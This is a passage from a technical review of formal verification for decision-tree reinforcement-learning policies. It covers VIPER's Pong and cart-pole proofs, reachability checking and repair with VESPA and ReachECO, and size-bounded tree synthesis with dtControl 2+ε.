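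The property to verify is that the player never loses, however long the game lasts. A solver cannot work through infinitely many steps, so the proof shows that whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it will be there again within 40 steps. Applying this repeatedly covers the whole game, because a ball that the paddle misses never comes back. The limit is 40 steps because the screen is 20 units high, so the ball travels at most 40 units vertically on its way down and back, and it is assumed to move vertically by at least 1 unit per step.

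Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a region of states, which the tests on the path to that leaf describe as a set of inequalities. Within the region the action is fixed, and between bounces the ball moves in a straight line, so the next state is a linear function of the current one. As an illustration, imagine a tree with a single test. If the ball is at $x \le 12$ the paddle moves one unit left, and otherwise it moves one unit right. The paddle's movement at step $t$ is then

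$$(x_{t-1} \le 12 \Rightarrow x_{p,t} = x_{p,t-1} - 1) \;\wedge\; (x_{t-1} > 12 \Rightarrow x_{p,t} = x_{p,t-1} + 1).$$

The full formula has one such case for each combination of a leaf and a type of movement, such as free flight or a bounce off the left wall. If $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are the resulting regions and $f_i$ is the linear rule in region $S_i$, one step of the game is

$$\phi_t = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \left(s_{t-1} \in S_i \Rightarrow s_t = f_i(s_{t-1})\right).$$

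The published formula joins the cases with "or" where it should use "and", which looks like a writing error. Each state lies in only one region, so the implications for the other regions hold automatically. With "or", any one of these would satisfy the whole formula, and the ball could jump anywhere. The solver would then have reported false counterexamples and could not have found the proof.

Let $\psi_t$ stand for "the ball is in the upper half at step $t$". The claim to prove is

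$$\psi_0 \wedge \phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_{40} \;\Rightarrow\; \psi_1 \vee \dots \vee \psi_{40}.$$

The solver receives the negation, which describes a game that starts in the upper half, follows the rules for 40 steps and never returns there. Any numbers that satisfy it describe a losing game, and if none exist, the tree never loses. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a general-purpose solver for formulas that mix logic and arithmetic.

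A neural network with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, also splits the state space into linear regions, so the same encoding is possible in principle. But each unit can be on or off, so 300 units allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, while a tree of 31 nodes has only 16 leaves. Even the tree allows $16^{40}$ sequences of leaves over 40 steps. Z3 can handle this many because most of them contradict the inequalities early on, and it can then discard every sequence that begins the same way.

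### A counterexample at the edge of the screen

VIPER's tree for toy Pong has 31 nodes and survived all 250 steps in each of 50 test games, as did the network it copied. Z3 nevertheless found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle then moves back and forth and can miss the ball.

Bastani and colleagues examined this game by hand and found two repairs. The first adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in a region where the tree had been taking a clearly poor one. The second leaves the tree unchanged and lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved that the player never loses, and each solver run took just under 5 seconds. The longer paddle is less practical, since engineers can rarely fix a robot by changing its environment.

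The original network does not lose this particular game, so the flaw came from the copying. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the network loses other games, and the proof for the tree does not show whether it does.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

The cart-pole state has four variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In this version, the cart must also travel to the right. The policy can push left or right, and the safety property is that the pole never leans too far from vertical. A 3-node tree, with one test and two actions, achieved the maximum score of 200. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the tree is safe from every starting state in which each variable lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

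This result is much weaker than the one for Pong. It covers only the first 10 steps of a 200-step task, because Bastani and colleagues had no way to extend it like the argument that Pong's ball returns to the upper half. They also replaced the true, nonlinear equations of motion with the linear approximation $s_{t+1} \approx As_t + Ba_t$. The approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof does not bound its error, so unlike an over-approximation it may miss states that the real pole can reach. The short horizon also matters in practice. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained three VIPER trees for cart-pole that all pass the 10-step check, and found that two can fail before step 200.

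Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, meaning that the system settles over time at its target, here an upright pole on a cart at rest. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, despite perfect scores, because the reward depends only on the pole staying up, even if it keeps wobbling. They therefore changed the oracle to a controller from classical control theory, computed from the equations of motion, and extracted a 3-node tree whose leaves contain linear formulas for the force on the cart.

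To prove this tree stable, they looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always decreasing as the system moves. A solver found one in 3.9 seconds, and it guarantees that the system settles whenever all four variables start within 0.03 of the target. An alternative that checks the state space piece by piece had covered only $10^{-15}$ of the corresponding volume after more than 10 minutes. The proof covers only states that remain in the leaf containing the target, so it effectively verifies one linear controller and makes little use of the tree. It also relies on a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, though a closer one than the 10-step proof used.

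### The speed comparison with networks

The best-known timing in the VIPER paper is for checking robustness, which is a different kind of property. A policy is $\varepsilon$-robust at a state $s_0$ if it chooses the same action in every state whose variables all lie within $\varepsilon$ of their values at $s_0$. Robustness concerns a single decision, so Bastani and colleagues could check it on Atari Pong without a model of the game, but the check doesn't show whether the paddle will reach the ball.

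For a tree, the largest safe $\varepsilon$ is easy to compute. The checker measures the distance from $s_0$ to the region of each leaf whose action differs from the one the tree takes at $s_0$, and keeps the smallest. On the 769-node tree, this took under 3 seconds for each of five randomly chosen states, and $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. On DAGGER's larger tree, it took 36 to 40 seconds.

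Bastani and colleagues ran the same test with Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and did not finish the fifth within an hour, even though it computed the distance only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The oracle that VIPER had copied reads the screen as an image, so they trained another network for this test on the same variables as the tree. The tree was therefore not a copy of the network that Reluplex checked.

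Network verifiers have since become much faster. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with 300 units each, are useful for comparison because researchers developed Reluplex to check them. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each solved all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check, many in only a few seconds. The best tools use linear functions to bound the network's output over a whole region of inputs, and they process many regions at once on graphics processors. When the bounds are too loose to decide, the tools split the region or consider separately the cases where a unit is on and where it is off.

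Nobody appears to have repeated the Pong test with these tools, but a small network that needs ten minutes for one robustness check is no longer typical. Some networks are still hard to check. The most successful tool in the competition solved 38 of 60 checks on image classifiers, a set that included many hard cases. Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so in the worst case the time can grow exponentially with network size. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to prefer a tree for checking single decisions than it was in 2018. The toy Pong proof is better evidence for trees, because it covers the policy's behavior over 40 steps and extends to games of any length.

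### What the copy costs

VIPER's trees compare one variable at a time with a threshold, so they need variables that are meaningful individually. The Pong network worked from pixels, which are not, so Bastani and colleagues extracted the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's motion from the image. They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems because most proofs need a model of the environment in terms of such variables anyway. However, the proof then assumes that the extraction is correct, and a tree proven never to lose could still lose if the ball's position is extracted wrongly.

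The requirement for known dynamics is also demanding. Bastani and colleagues argue that equations of motion are available for most real robots, including complex walking ones. They had no such equations for their Atari example, so although the 769-node tree plays perfectly, they could establish only its robustness around individual states.

Trees also grow quickly on harder tasks. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of about 4%. Bastani and colleagues report no proof about this tree. It is finite and a program can read it, but it is not succinct. More recently, *DiPRL* (2026) reports larger losses on some tasks. VIPER matches its oracle on cart-pole but scores 164 against 283 when landing a simulated spacecraft, and 0.55 against 0.97 in a puzzle where the agent must find a key and open a door.

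*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distils the networks of a team of agents, each observing 50 features, into decision trees for verification. Each agent's tree has about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. When fitting the trees, the method counts disagreements with the network equally in every state. VIPER's results in Pong suggest that weighting disagreements by state might give smaller trees.

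### Copying a network into a grid

*Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2022) describes a method that copies a network into a grid instead of a tree. The method divides the state space into equal boxes and gives each box one action. It works on a network already trained in the ordinary way, whereas Trainify, which Peng Jin and Min Zhang also worked on, trains the network on boxes from the start.

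To choose the action for a box, the algorithm picks five random states inside it and runs the network on each. If at least four of the outputs agree, the box gets that action, and otherwise the algorithm draws five new states. For continuous actions such as a force, it averages the outputs. The later proof is about the actions stored in the boxes, so the sampling does not weaken it, but the agent has to use those actions in place of the network. In 500 test episodes on each of four control tasks, the copies scored close to the networks.

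The algorithm then builds a finite, over-approximated model as Trainify does, starting from one box. If a fact such as "the position is above 0.5" holds in only part of a box, the algorithm replaces the box with two copies, one where the fact is true and one where it is false, and gives both the same successors. The model checker Spot combines the model with an automaton for the negation of the LTL property, as the corridor example did with a chain. If no run of the combined system is accepting, the property holds.

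| Task | Property | Boxes | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | At position 0.2, the velocity is always above 0.01 | 1.2 million | 2,687 s | Proved |
| Mountain car | The car eventually passes position 0.5 | 1.2 million | 2,691 s | Proved |
| Pendulum | The angle always stays between −90° and 90° | 728 | 5 s | Proved |
| Pendulum | Whenever the angle is negative, the angular velocity is positive then or later | 728 | 6 s | Not proved |
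| Tora (cart on a spring) | All four variables always stay between −2 and 2 | 1.0 million | 2,731 s | Proved for 24 steps |
| Four-car platoon | Neighbouring cars never collide | 9,721 | 154 s | Proved |

LTL is useful for the second pendulum property, which concerns how the system responds each time something happens. A check for collisions or for reaching a goal cannot express this. This is also the property that failed. Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to runs that exist only in the over-approximated model, so the real pendulum may well satisfy it. For Tora, they stopped after a million boxes, which covered only 24 steps.

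As with Trainify, the checking time hardly depends on the network's size. When the mountain car's network grew from 16 to 200 units per layer, the check took 2,574 seconds instead of 2,567. The number of boxes the system can reach matters far more. The platoon has seven variables, but it needed under 10,000 boxes because its cars stay within a small part of the state space. The mountain car has only two variables but needed over a million boxes, even with starting positions limited to between −0.5 and −0.4999. At that size, the copy is close to the table of states and actions that a succinct policy should replace. It is far larger than a 31-node tree, but a model checker can still use it because it is finite.

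## Longer proofs and repair for cart-pole trees

The cart-pole proof of Bastani and colleagues covered only 10 steps, and their Pong tree had a flaw that was not in the network it copied. Two later methods address these problems. SYMPOL trains the tree directly by reinforcement learning, so there is no network to copy. VESPA tries to prove such a tree safe over many more steps and, when the proof fails, trains the tree further on the states that led to the failure.

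### Training a tree directly

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by gradient descent. This method computes how a small change to each number in the policy would affect the reward, then adjusts all the numbers to increase the reward. It fails for an ordinary decision tree. If a node tests whether the pole's angle is at least 0.01 radians, moving the threshold slightly leaves the action unchanged in almost every state, so the gradient is zero.

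Soft decision trees avoid the problem by sending each state down both branches with different weights, but someone then has to convert them into ordinary trees. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found that this conversion cut the average cart-pole score from 500, the maximum, to 128. Their own method, SYMPOL, keeps hard tests throughout training. It computes the outcome of a test on variable $x_i$ with threshold $\tau$ as

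$$s = \mathrm{round}\big(\sigma(x_i - \tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

so $s$ is 1 if $x_i \ge \tau$ and 0 otherwise. A tree with one test then outputs $s\,a_1 + (1-s)\,a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the contents of its two leaves.

When SYMPOL computes gradients, it leaves out the rounding and uses the slope of $\sigma$, a method called the straight-through operator. The slope is 0.25 at the threshold and 0.007 at a distance of 5, so the states nearest the threshold have the most influence on where the threshold moves. The gradient is approximate because it is computed for a smoother function than the one the agent uses to act.

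SYMPOL learns which variable to test in the same way. Each test holds a score for every variable and uses only the highest-scoring one, but the gradient calculation skips that selection, so the other scores can change too. *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design for classifying data. Each test also stores a separate threshold for every variable, because a threshold that suits an angle is unlikely to suit a velocity.

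With these gradients, a standard algorithm such as PPO can train the tree much as it would train a network. During training, a neural network estimates future reward for PPO, but the finished agent doesn't use that network. Training a tree is less stable than training a network because changing the top test can send many states to different leaves. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount.

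On the 500-step version of cart-pole, SYMPOL's trees scored 500, while VIPER's scored 457 at a depth of 5 and 480 at a depth of 8. VIPER's earlier perfect score of 200 was on a shorter, easier version. SYMPOL's cart-pole trees averaged 39 nodes after pruning. In a simulated spacecraft landing task, however, SYMPOL's trees scored −57 while a network scored 241, so direct training does not make a small tree good enough for every task. Direct training also does not prove that a tree is safe.

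### Cutting a box along the tree's leaves

VESPA, by König and colleagues, checks a tree by computing its reachable sets, which it represents as boxes. Each test in the tree uses a single variable, so every leaf also covers a box. VESPA can therefore split each reachable box exactly at the leaf boundaries and apply one action to each piece.

Consider a simplified pole with only an angle $\theta$, in radians, and an angular velocity $\omega$, in radians per second. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds and adds $0.02\,\omega$ to the angle. Pushing the cart left adds 0.3 to $\omega$, and pushing it right subtracts 0.3. The tree has one test: if $\theta \le 0.01$ it pushes left, and otherwise it pushes right. Suppose the current box has $\theta$ between −0.02 and 0.04 and $\omega$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The threshold cuts it in two:

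| Piece | Action | New $\theta$ | New $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ from −0.02 to 0.01 | Push left | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| $\theta$ from 0.01 to 0.04 | Push right | 0.00 to 0.05 | −0.8 to 0.2 |

Both new boxes stay well within the cart-pole limit of about 0.21 radians, or 12 degrees, so this step is safe. VESPA then cuts each of them again. In general, if $S_i$ is the collection of boxes after $i$ steps, the next collection is

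$$S_{i+1} = \mathrm{Reduce}\Big(\bigcup_{b \in S_i}\; \bigcup_{j=1}^{L} \big\{\hat f(b \cap R_j,\, a_j)\big\}\Big),$$

where $R_j$ is the region of leaf $j$, $a_j$ is its action, $L$ is the number of leaves, and $\hat f$ is an over-approximation of the dynamics. "Reduce" drops duplicates and any box that lies inside another box produced by the same action. This loses nothing, because every state the smaller box could lead to is also one that the larger box could lead to. It saves memory, which matters because every cut adds to the number of boxes.

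The new boxes contain states that the pole cannot reach, such as the corner $\theta = 0.02$, $\omega = -0.2$ in the first row of the table. The pole reaches an angle of 0.02 only if it starts with a velocity of 0.5, which the push raises to 0.8. A violation in such a corner would be a false alarm, but a "safe" verdict is still a proof. König and colleagues round every bound outwards, so arithmetic errors by the computer cannot invalidate the proof.

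VESPA can replace boxes with zonotopes, symmetric shapes whose simplest two-dimensional form is a parallelogram. Zonotopes can represent the result of linear dynamics exactly. In the example, the true result of the first piece is a parallelogram, so a zonotope would exclude the impossible corner. But cutting this parallelogram at $\theta = 0$ leaves a triangle on the right, which isn't a zonotope, so VESPA has to enclose it in a larger shape. Boxes are therefore better when the tree cuts the reachable set often, and zonotopes are better when the variables depend strongly on one another. König and colleagues used boxes for cart-pole and zonotopes for mountain car.

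### High scores and missing proofs

Cart-pole is a favourable case for judging safety by reward, because the agent earns one point for every step until the pole leans too far or the cart leaves the track, so a policy that never fails gets the maximum score. König and colleagues tested whether a near-maximum average also indicates safety. They took three VIPER trees and three SYMPOL trees that had averaged at least 490 out of 500, and tried to prove that each keeps the pole and the cart within their limits for 200 steps.

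All six trees passed at 10 steps, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps. VESPA could verify one of them for only 27 steps. Two of the VIPER trees actually fail before step 200, one of them from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including a failure. Ranking the trees by their averages also gave a different order from ranking them by the number of steps VESPA could verify.

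The other four trees may still be safe despite the missing proofs. VESPA's over-approximation is small at each step, with a median excess of at most 0.02% of the box's true width, but it builds up. A box that extends slightly too far may cross a threshold and gain an extra piece with the wrong action, and later steps carry that piece further away.

A check by König and colleagues suggests that many of the first violations on cart-pole were false alarms. They divided the starting states that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box was safe beyond the step at which the original check had failed. The number of verified steps is therefore a lower limit on how long a tree stays safe, and sometimes a loose one. König and colleagues argue that such false alarms cannot matter much for repair because training on the counterexamples clearly helps, which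 is reasonable as far as training goes.

### Training on the states behind a failure

When a check fails, VESPA tries to repair the tree by training from states before the violation, because in the violating box the pole has already fallen too far. It finds these earlier states by running the dynamics backwards, using the actions recorded with each box. In the simplified example, undoing a push to the left means subtracting 0.3 from the angular velocity and then subtracting 0.02 times the result from the angle.

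For cart-pole, VESPA goes back 10 steps, or a fifth of a second. König and colleagues chose this number after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14. In mountain car, the car fails if it hasn't reached the hilltop after 200 steps. The mistake may have come at any point, so VESPA goes back to the start.

PPO then trains the tree for another 100,000 steps. Half the episodes start in the regions that VESPA has traced back, and the other half start in the usual way so that the tree still performs well in ordinary states. Each traced region is equally likely to be chosen, however small it is. Ordinary starts alone would almost never include a failure as rare as 12 in 100 million, because 100,000 steps amount to only about 500 full episodes of 200 steps.

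VESPA checks the new tree and keeps it only if the proof has not become weaker. For cart-pole, the new tree must be provably safe for at least as many steps as the previous one. For mountain car, more of the starting positions must provably lead to the goal, unless the proof is already complete. The cycle repeats up to 11 times for cart-pole and 5 times for mountain car.

König and colleagues tested how much the counterexamples contribute by running the same procedure with only ordinary starting states. This version also checks every new tree and rejects those that do worse, so it is a stronger baseline than longer training alone.

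| | Before | With counterexample starts | With ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean steps proved, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: mean score, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Cart-pole: runs that ended for lack of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Mountain car: starting positions proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Mountain car: runs with a complete proof | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
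| Mountain car: mean score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On cart-pole, the counterexamples mainly made progress faster. With them, the trees were safe for a mean of at least 85.1 steps after two rounds of training, compared with ten rounds to get that far from ordinary starts. The final difference is harder to judge because most runs ended when the verifier ran out of memory, which gives only a lower limit on the number of safe steps. König and colleagues paired runs that began from the same tree and random seed. The counterexamples did better in 14 pairs and worse in 2, and the other 32 pairs were tied or impossible to rank.

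No cart-pole run produced a proof covering all 200 steps. Even 92.7 steps cover less than two seconds of balancing. König and colleagues also started the runs only from trees whose first check had found a violation before memory ran out, which excluded 13 training seeds.

The cart-pole score fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest this is because the extra training stops each episode at step 200, while the score counts up to 500 steps. The cut-off cannot explain the whole fall, because the comparison runs had the same cut-off and fell only to 477. The rest probably comes from spending half the training on rare, difficult states. The median score was still 492, so a minority of trees account for most of the fall.

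Results were much better for mountain car, which has two state variables. The car always starts at rest, at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. König and colleagues divided that range into 16,384 intervals and checked each one separately. The proof covers every interval in 53 of the 60 runs, and the average score rose. Most of this improvement came from the extra training and the checks on each new tree, since 46 runs succeeded without counterexamples. The 60 runs started from only six distinct policies, so they are weaker evidence for the gap between 53 and 46 than runs from 60 independent policies would be.

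False alarms were rare on mountain car. In a coarser version of the check, 98.6% of the starting intervals without a proof contained a simulated run that missed the goal.

### Patching a controller locally

Retraining changes the whole tree, so it can lose reward in states that had no problem. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) propose ReachECO, which changes individual regions instead. It works on controllers that, like Trainify's, assign one action to each grid cell.

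When a reachable box becomes unsafe, ReachECO looks for another action that would keep it safe for the next step. If there is none, the mistake came earlier, so the algorithm goes back one step and looks for actions that stay safe for two steps, then three, and so on. A solver then chooses one action for each affected cell so that all the repairs work together, and the rest of the controller stays unchanged. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, either with a controller that passes the check or with the answer "unknown". VESPA instead goes back a fixed number of steps and uses PPO to find a better action.

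In one test, a controller for a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough for a proof and took 42 seconds. The repaired regions may have contained rare failures or only false alarms, and the successful repair doesn't show which, because a patch removes both.

In another test, the controller had to follow a car without hitting it. ReachECO proved all five repaired controllers safe for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When the algorithm was given in advance the states that make a crash unavoidable, it changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour, whereas retraining the same kind of controller on counterexamples changed 97%.

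A tree can be patched in a similar way, as Bastani and colleagues did when they added a test to their Pong tree by hand. But separating a single box from its surroundings can take two tests per variable, or eight for cart-pole, so a long list of patches could quickly become larger than a 39-node tree. ReachECO's search also needs much more computation when the mistake occurs many steps before the failure.

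### Safety between one decision and the next

VESPA checks the state only when the tree chooses an action. That is enough for the standard cart-pole simulator, which defines the state only at those moments. A physical pole keeps moving between checks, and it could cross a limit and return before the next one.

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues addressed this in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023). The environment follows differential equations, and the tree chooses a new action at regular intervals. For each interval, their algorithm computes one set that contains every state the system passes through and another for the states it can be in at the end. It checks the first set for violations and splits the second along the tree's thresholds to begin the next interval.

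The sets are Taylor models, each consisting of a polynomial and an interval that bounds its error. They can follow curved shapes closely but are hard to cut, so the algorithm encloses each set in a box before cutting it. This enclosure is the main source of imprecision. The error matters most when the reachable set keeps crossing thresholds, so the number of crossings affects the difficulty of a proof more than the size of the tree does.

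Their largest tree has 177 nodes and steers a simulated quadrotor through a corridor for 30 decisions. The proof covers the full set of starting states and took under seven minutes. An earlier proof for the network that the tree imitates required splitting the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes.

For cart-pole, Schilling and colleagues proved that a VIPER tree keeps the pole within 0.06 radians of vertical forever. Their starting states include all those in VESPA's check, and their angle limit is more than three times as strict. The proof works because eventually every newly computed box lies inside boxes the algorithm has already found. Together, those boxes form an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the starting states and the system cannot leave.

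The 2023 method might not have completed VESPA's proofs. Its tree has only five nodes and two tests, on the pole's angle and angular velocity. The tree ignores the cart, so the invariant needs only those two variables, and the proof does not limit where the cart goes. VESPA also requires the cart to stay on its track, and it has to follow all four variables through a larger tree. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a harder version of the task in which the pole starts out hanging down.

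For mountain car, their nine-node tree provably gets the car to the hilltop within 132 steps, but only from about the middle 30% of the starting range that VESPA covers. The two proofs also use different versions of the task, because VESPA's car can vary its engine force continuously.

No algorithm can settle such questions for every tree when the number of steps is unlimited. Schilling and colleagues proved this even for an environment in which the action is the amount by which each variable changes. The state variables can hold the contents of a computer's memory while the leaves carry out its program, so deciding whether the system ever reaches its goal would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. With a fixed number of steps the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder.

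## Shrinking a grid robot's controller within a stated loss

VIPER and SYMPOL produce a tree before the engineer knows how well it performs. If the environment is a finite MDP with known probabilities, a tool can instead take an allowed loss as input and look for a small tree that stays within it. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool.

The model checker Storm computes the tool's policies, which this field usually calls controllers, from the MDP rather than by reinforcement learning. The tool therefore cannot help with a robot whose environment nobody has modelled. Given a finite model, much of the method also applies to learned policies. The final check needs only the tree and the MDP, so it would work equally well on a tree copied from a network, and several of the rules for deciding which states matter depend on the MDP alone. Anyone who can solve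 the whole MDP has little reason to learn a policy, so the method suits learned policies best when the MDP covers only the part of the environment that matters for safety.

### From 33 nodes to 5

The paper's example is a robot on a hillside modeled as a grid. The robot can move up, down, left or right, but every move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. It must reach a place that needs repair without hitting an obstacle, which is a reach-avoid property.

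A tree that reproduces Storm's action in every state has 33 nodes. A robot that follows the optimal controller never reaches many of those states, such as those in the column $x=0$, so the tree doesn't need the right action there. Leaving out such states and a few other irrelevant choices reduces the tree to 21 nodes, and the robot still succeeds with the highest possible probability.

If the user accepts a loss of 0.001 in that probability, 5 nodes are enough. The tree has two tests and three actions, which move the robot up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down. In some places the optimal controller moves the robot right where the small tree keeps it climbing, and a climbing robot can slide back several times and hit an obstacle below it. The loss is small because repeated slides are rare. For example, the probability of three in a row is $0.1^3 = 0.001$.

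### What the loss measures

Let $V(s_0)$ be the best success probability that any controller can achieve from the initial state $s_0$, and $V^T(s_0)$ the probability that the tree $T$ achieves. The tree is $\varepsilon$-optimal if

$$|V^T(s_0) - V(s_0)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The condition covers only runs from $s_0$, so the tree may act badly in states that the robot rarely reaches. The loss is also absolute, so if the best controller fails once in 10,000 runs, a loss of 0.001 allows 11 failures in 10,000. For a safety requirement, comparing the tree's own failure probability with the required bound is therefore better than relying on a small $\varepsilon$.

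The condition also protects only the stated objective. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from cruise control, where a car must never hit the car in front and should preferably keep the gap small. The safe controller is a table with 300,000 lines, and an exact tree for it has 987 nodes. The table often allows several safe actions in a state. When the tool may pick any one of them, the tree shrinks to 3 nodes, but the car then brakes to its minimum speed and stays there, which is safe but doesn't keep the gap small. An expert who supplied tests based on the equations of motion got a tree with 11 nodes that kept every allowed action and performed optimally.

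### Reductions that keep the bound

The orchard game of Volk and colleagues showed that Storm's arbitrary choices between equally good actions can make a policy hard to compress. dtControl 2+ε therefore starts by listing several acceptable actions for each state where it can. For objectives such as reaching a goal, it lists only actions that have the best value and also some chance of bringing the robot closer to the goal. The second condition is needed because an action can have the best value without making progress. For example, two adjoining rooms might each have one door to the goal and one to the other room. Both doors have the value 1, because a robot in either room can still reach the goal, but a controller that always picks the connecting door never gets there. If all actions in a state have the same value, the tool also permits a random choice, which eventually leads to the goal.

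The tool then removes a state from the list if any of these conditions holds:

- No controller that follows the list ever reaches the state.
- Every available action is acceptable.
- The system is certain to arrive at one particular later state, whatever the controller does on the way.
- The best and worst controllers differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in their success probability from that state onwards. This difference is the state's agency.

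Only the last rule can cost anything. One might expect its losses to add up over many removed states, but Kinská and colleagues prove that the total is at most $\varepsilon$. In outline, take the first low-agency state $s$ that a run enters. Until then, the removals have not affected the chance of success. From then on, even the worst behaviour loses at most $\varepsilon$, including anything that happens in other low-agency states. If $q_s$ is the probability that $s$ is the first such state, then

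$$V(s_0) - V^T(s_0) = \sum_s q_s\,\big(V(s) - V^T(s)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

because the probabilities $q_s$ add up to at most 1. The proof covers every tree that picks a listed action in each remaining state.

The agency rule is cautious, as the corridor robot shows. From near the obstacle, the eventual collision risk is 32% if the robot always backs off slowly and 62.5% if it always backs off fast. With an allowed loss of 0.05, the rule must therefore keep this choice. But the robot gets near the obstacle on only a tenth of its trips, so a tree that always chose to back off fast would raise the risk from the start state by 3 percentage points, which is within the allowed loss.

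### Reductions that need a check

To find such savings, the tool has to build a smaller tree and measure its loss. One way to get a smaller tree is to stop splitting a leaf once most of its states share an action, and use that action for the whole leaf. The tool starts with a low threshold for the share of states that must agree, and raises it if the loss exceeds the stated limit. By the sixth attempt at the latest, all the states in a leaf must agree.

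Another way is to prune the finished tree. The tool tries replacing each test that leads to two leaves with a single leaf, runs the model checker on each resulting tree, and keeps the replacement that adds the least loss. It repeats this until any further replacement would push the loss above $\varepsilon$.

Neither method can guarantee in advance that the loss will stay within $\varepsilon$, because one wrong action can lead the robot into states where the tree makes further mistakes. Storm therefore checks the finished tree in the MDP before the tool returns it. If the loss is too large, the tool relaxes the risky shortcuts and builds the tree again. When Kinská and colleagues reimplemented a 2015 method that weights states by how often they occur in simulation and ignores those that never do, some of its trees did lose more than $\varepsilon$.

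When it builds a tree, dtControl 2+ε can also give more weight to states where mistakes matter more. One option is to weight each state by the gap between the values of its best and worst actions, as VIPER does. VIPER has to rely on the network's estimates of these values, while dtControl 2+ε gets them from the model checker.

The model checker's values are not always exact. On 10 of the 38 benchmarks in the study, a second check of Storm's supposedly optimal controller gave a value that differed from the first by more than $10^{-14}$, so the tool aborted when the allowed loss was zero.

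### Objectives that need memory

An LTL objective may require memory, which Storm supplies by pairing the MDP with an automaton, as in the corridor example. dtControl 2+ε treats the automaton's state as one more variable, so a tree can test "memory ≤ 1" as well as "$x$ ≤ 3". It returns the automaton along with the tree because the automaton is needed to update the memory as the robot moves.

These trees are hard to read. Storm numbers the automaton's states arbitrarily, and the numbers may change from one run to the next, so an engineer can't learn anything about the formula from "memory ≤ 1". The node count also leaves out the automaton, which can be much larger than the tree. Kinská and colleagues tried the feature only on a few examples of their own, because no established MDP benchmarks exist for richer LTL objectives. None of the other tools in their comparison supports LTL.

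### The benchmark comparison

The comparison covers 38 models, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. One competing tool, dtControl 2, copies Storm's controller exactly. Another, dtPAYNT, from *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025), searches for the best controller within a maximum depth that the user sets.

Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a slippery maze. The optimal controller reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average but needs a tree of depth 4. At depth 2, the best possible average is 13.3 steps. To find such a tree, dtPAYNT computes the best controller with no size limit and uses a solver to check whether a tree of the required depth can represent it. If not, dtPAYNT uses the conflict the solver finds to divide the candidate trees into smaller groups to search. It can skip a group when even the best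 unrestricted controller for that group is no better than a tree it has already found.

The third competitor, dtNESt, starts with dtControl 2's tree and uses dtPAYNT to shrink parts of it.

| Tool | Result compared with dtControl 2+ε |
|---|---|
| dtControl 2 | Always a larger tree, by a factor of more than 100 on 12 models |
| dtPAYNT | Solved only 15 of 38 models, with a larger tree on 9 |
| dtNESt | Never a smaller tree, at least twice the size on 23 models and over 10 times on 10 |

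Each competitor had 20 minutes and 16 GB of memory per model. dtControl 2+ε and dtNESt each finished all but one model, while the other two often timed out. dtPAYNT also ran out of memory on many models, and with 128 GB it mostly timed out on those instead. Its larger trees are surprising because it should find the smallest depth, and Kinská and colleagues suspect an internal time limit or a bug.

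The table somewhat favors dtControl 2+ε because it uses the smallest tree from 12 configurations of the tool. A set of three configurations with a combined 20 minutes still beat dtNESt with few exceptions. dtControl 2 and dtNESt also had to produce trees without any loss, because dtControl 2 has no option to allow loss and dtNESt mostly crashed when loss was allowed.

At a loss of 0.01, dtControl 2+ε needed at most 15 nodes on 30 of the 38 models, and on 18 of them it needed only one. A one-node tree names a single action. The controller takes that action whenever it is available and otherwise picks an available action at random.

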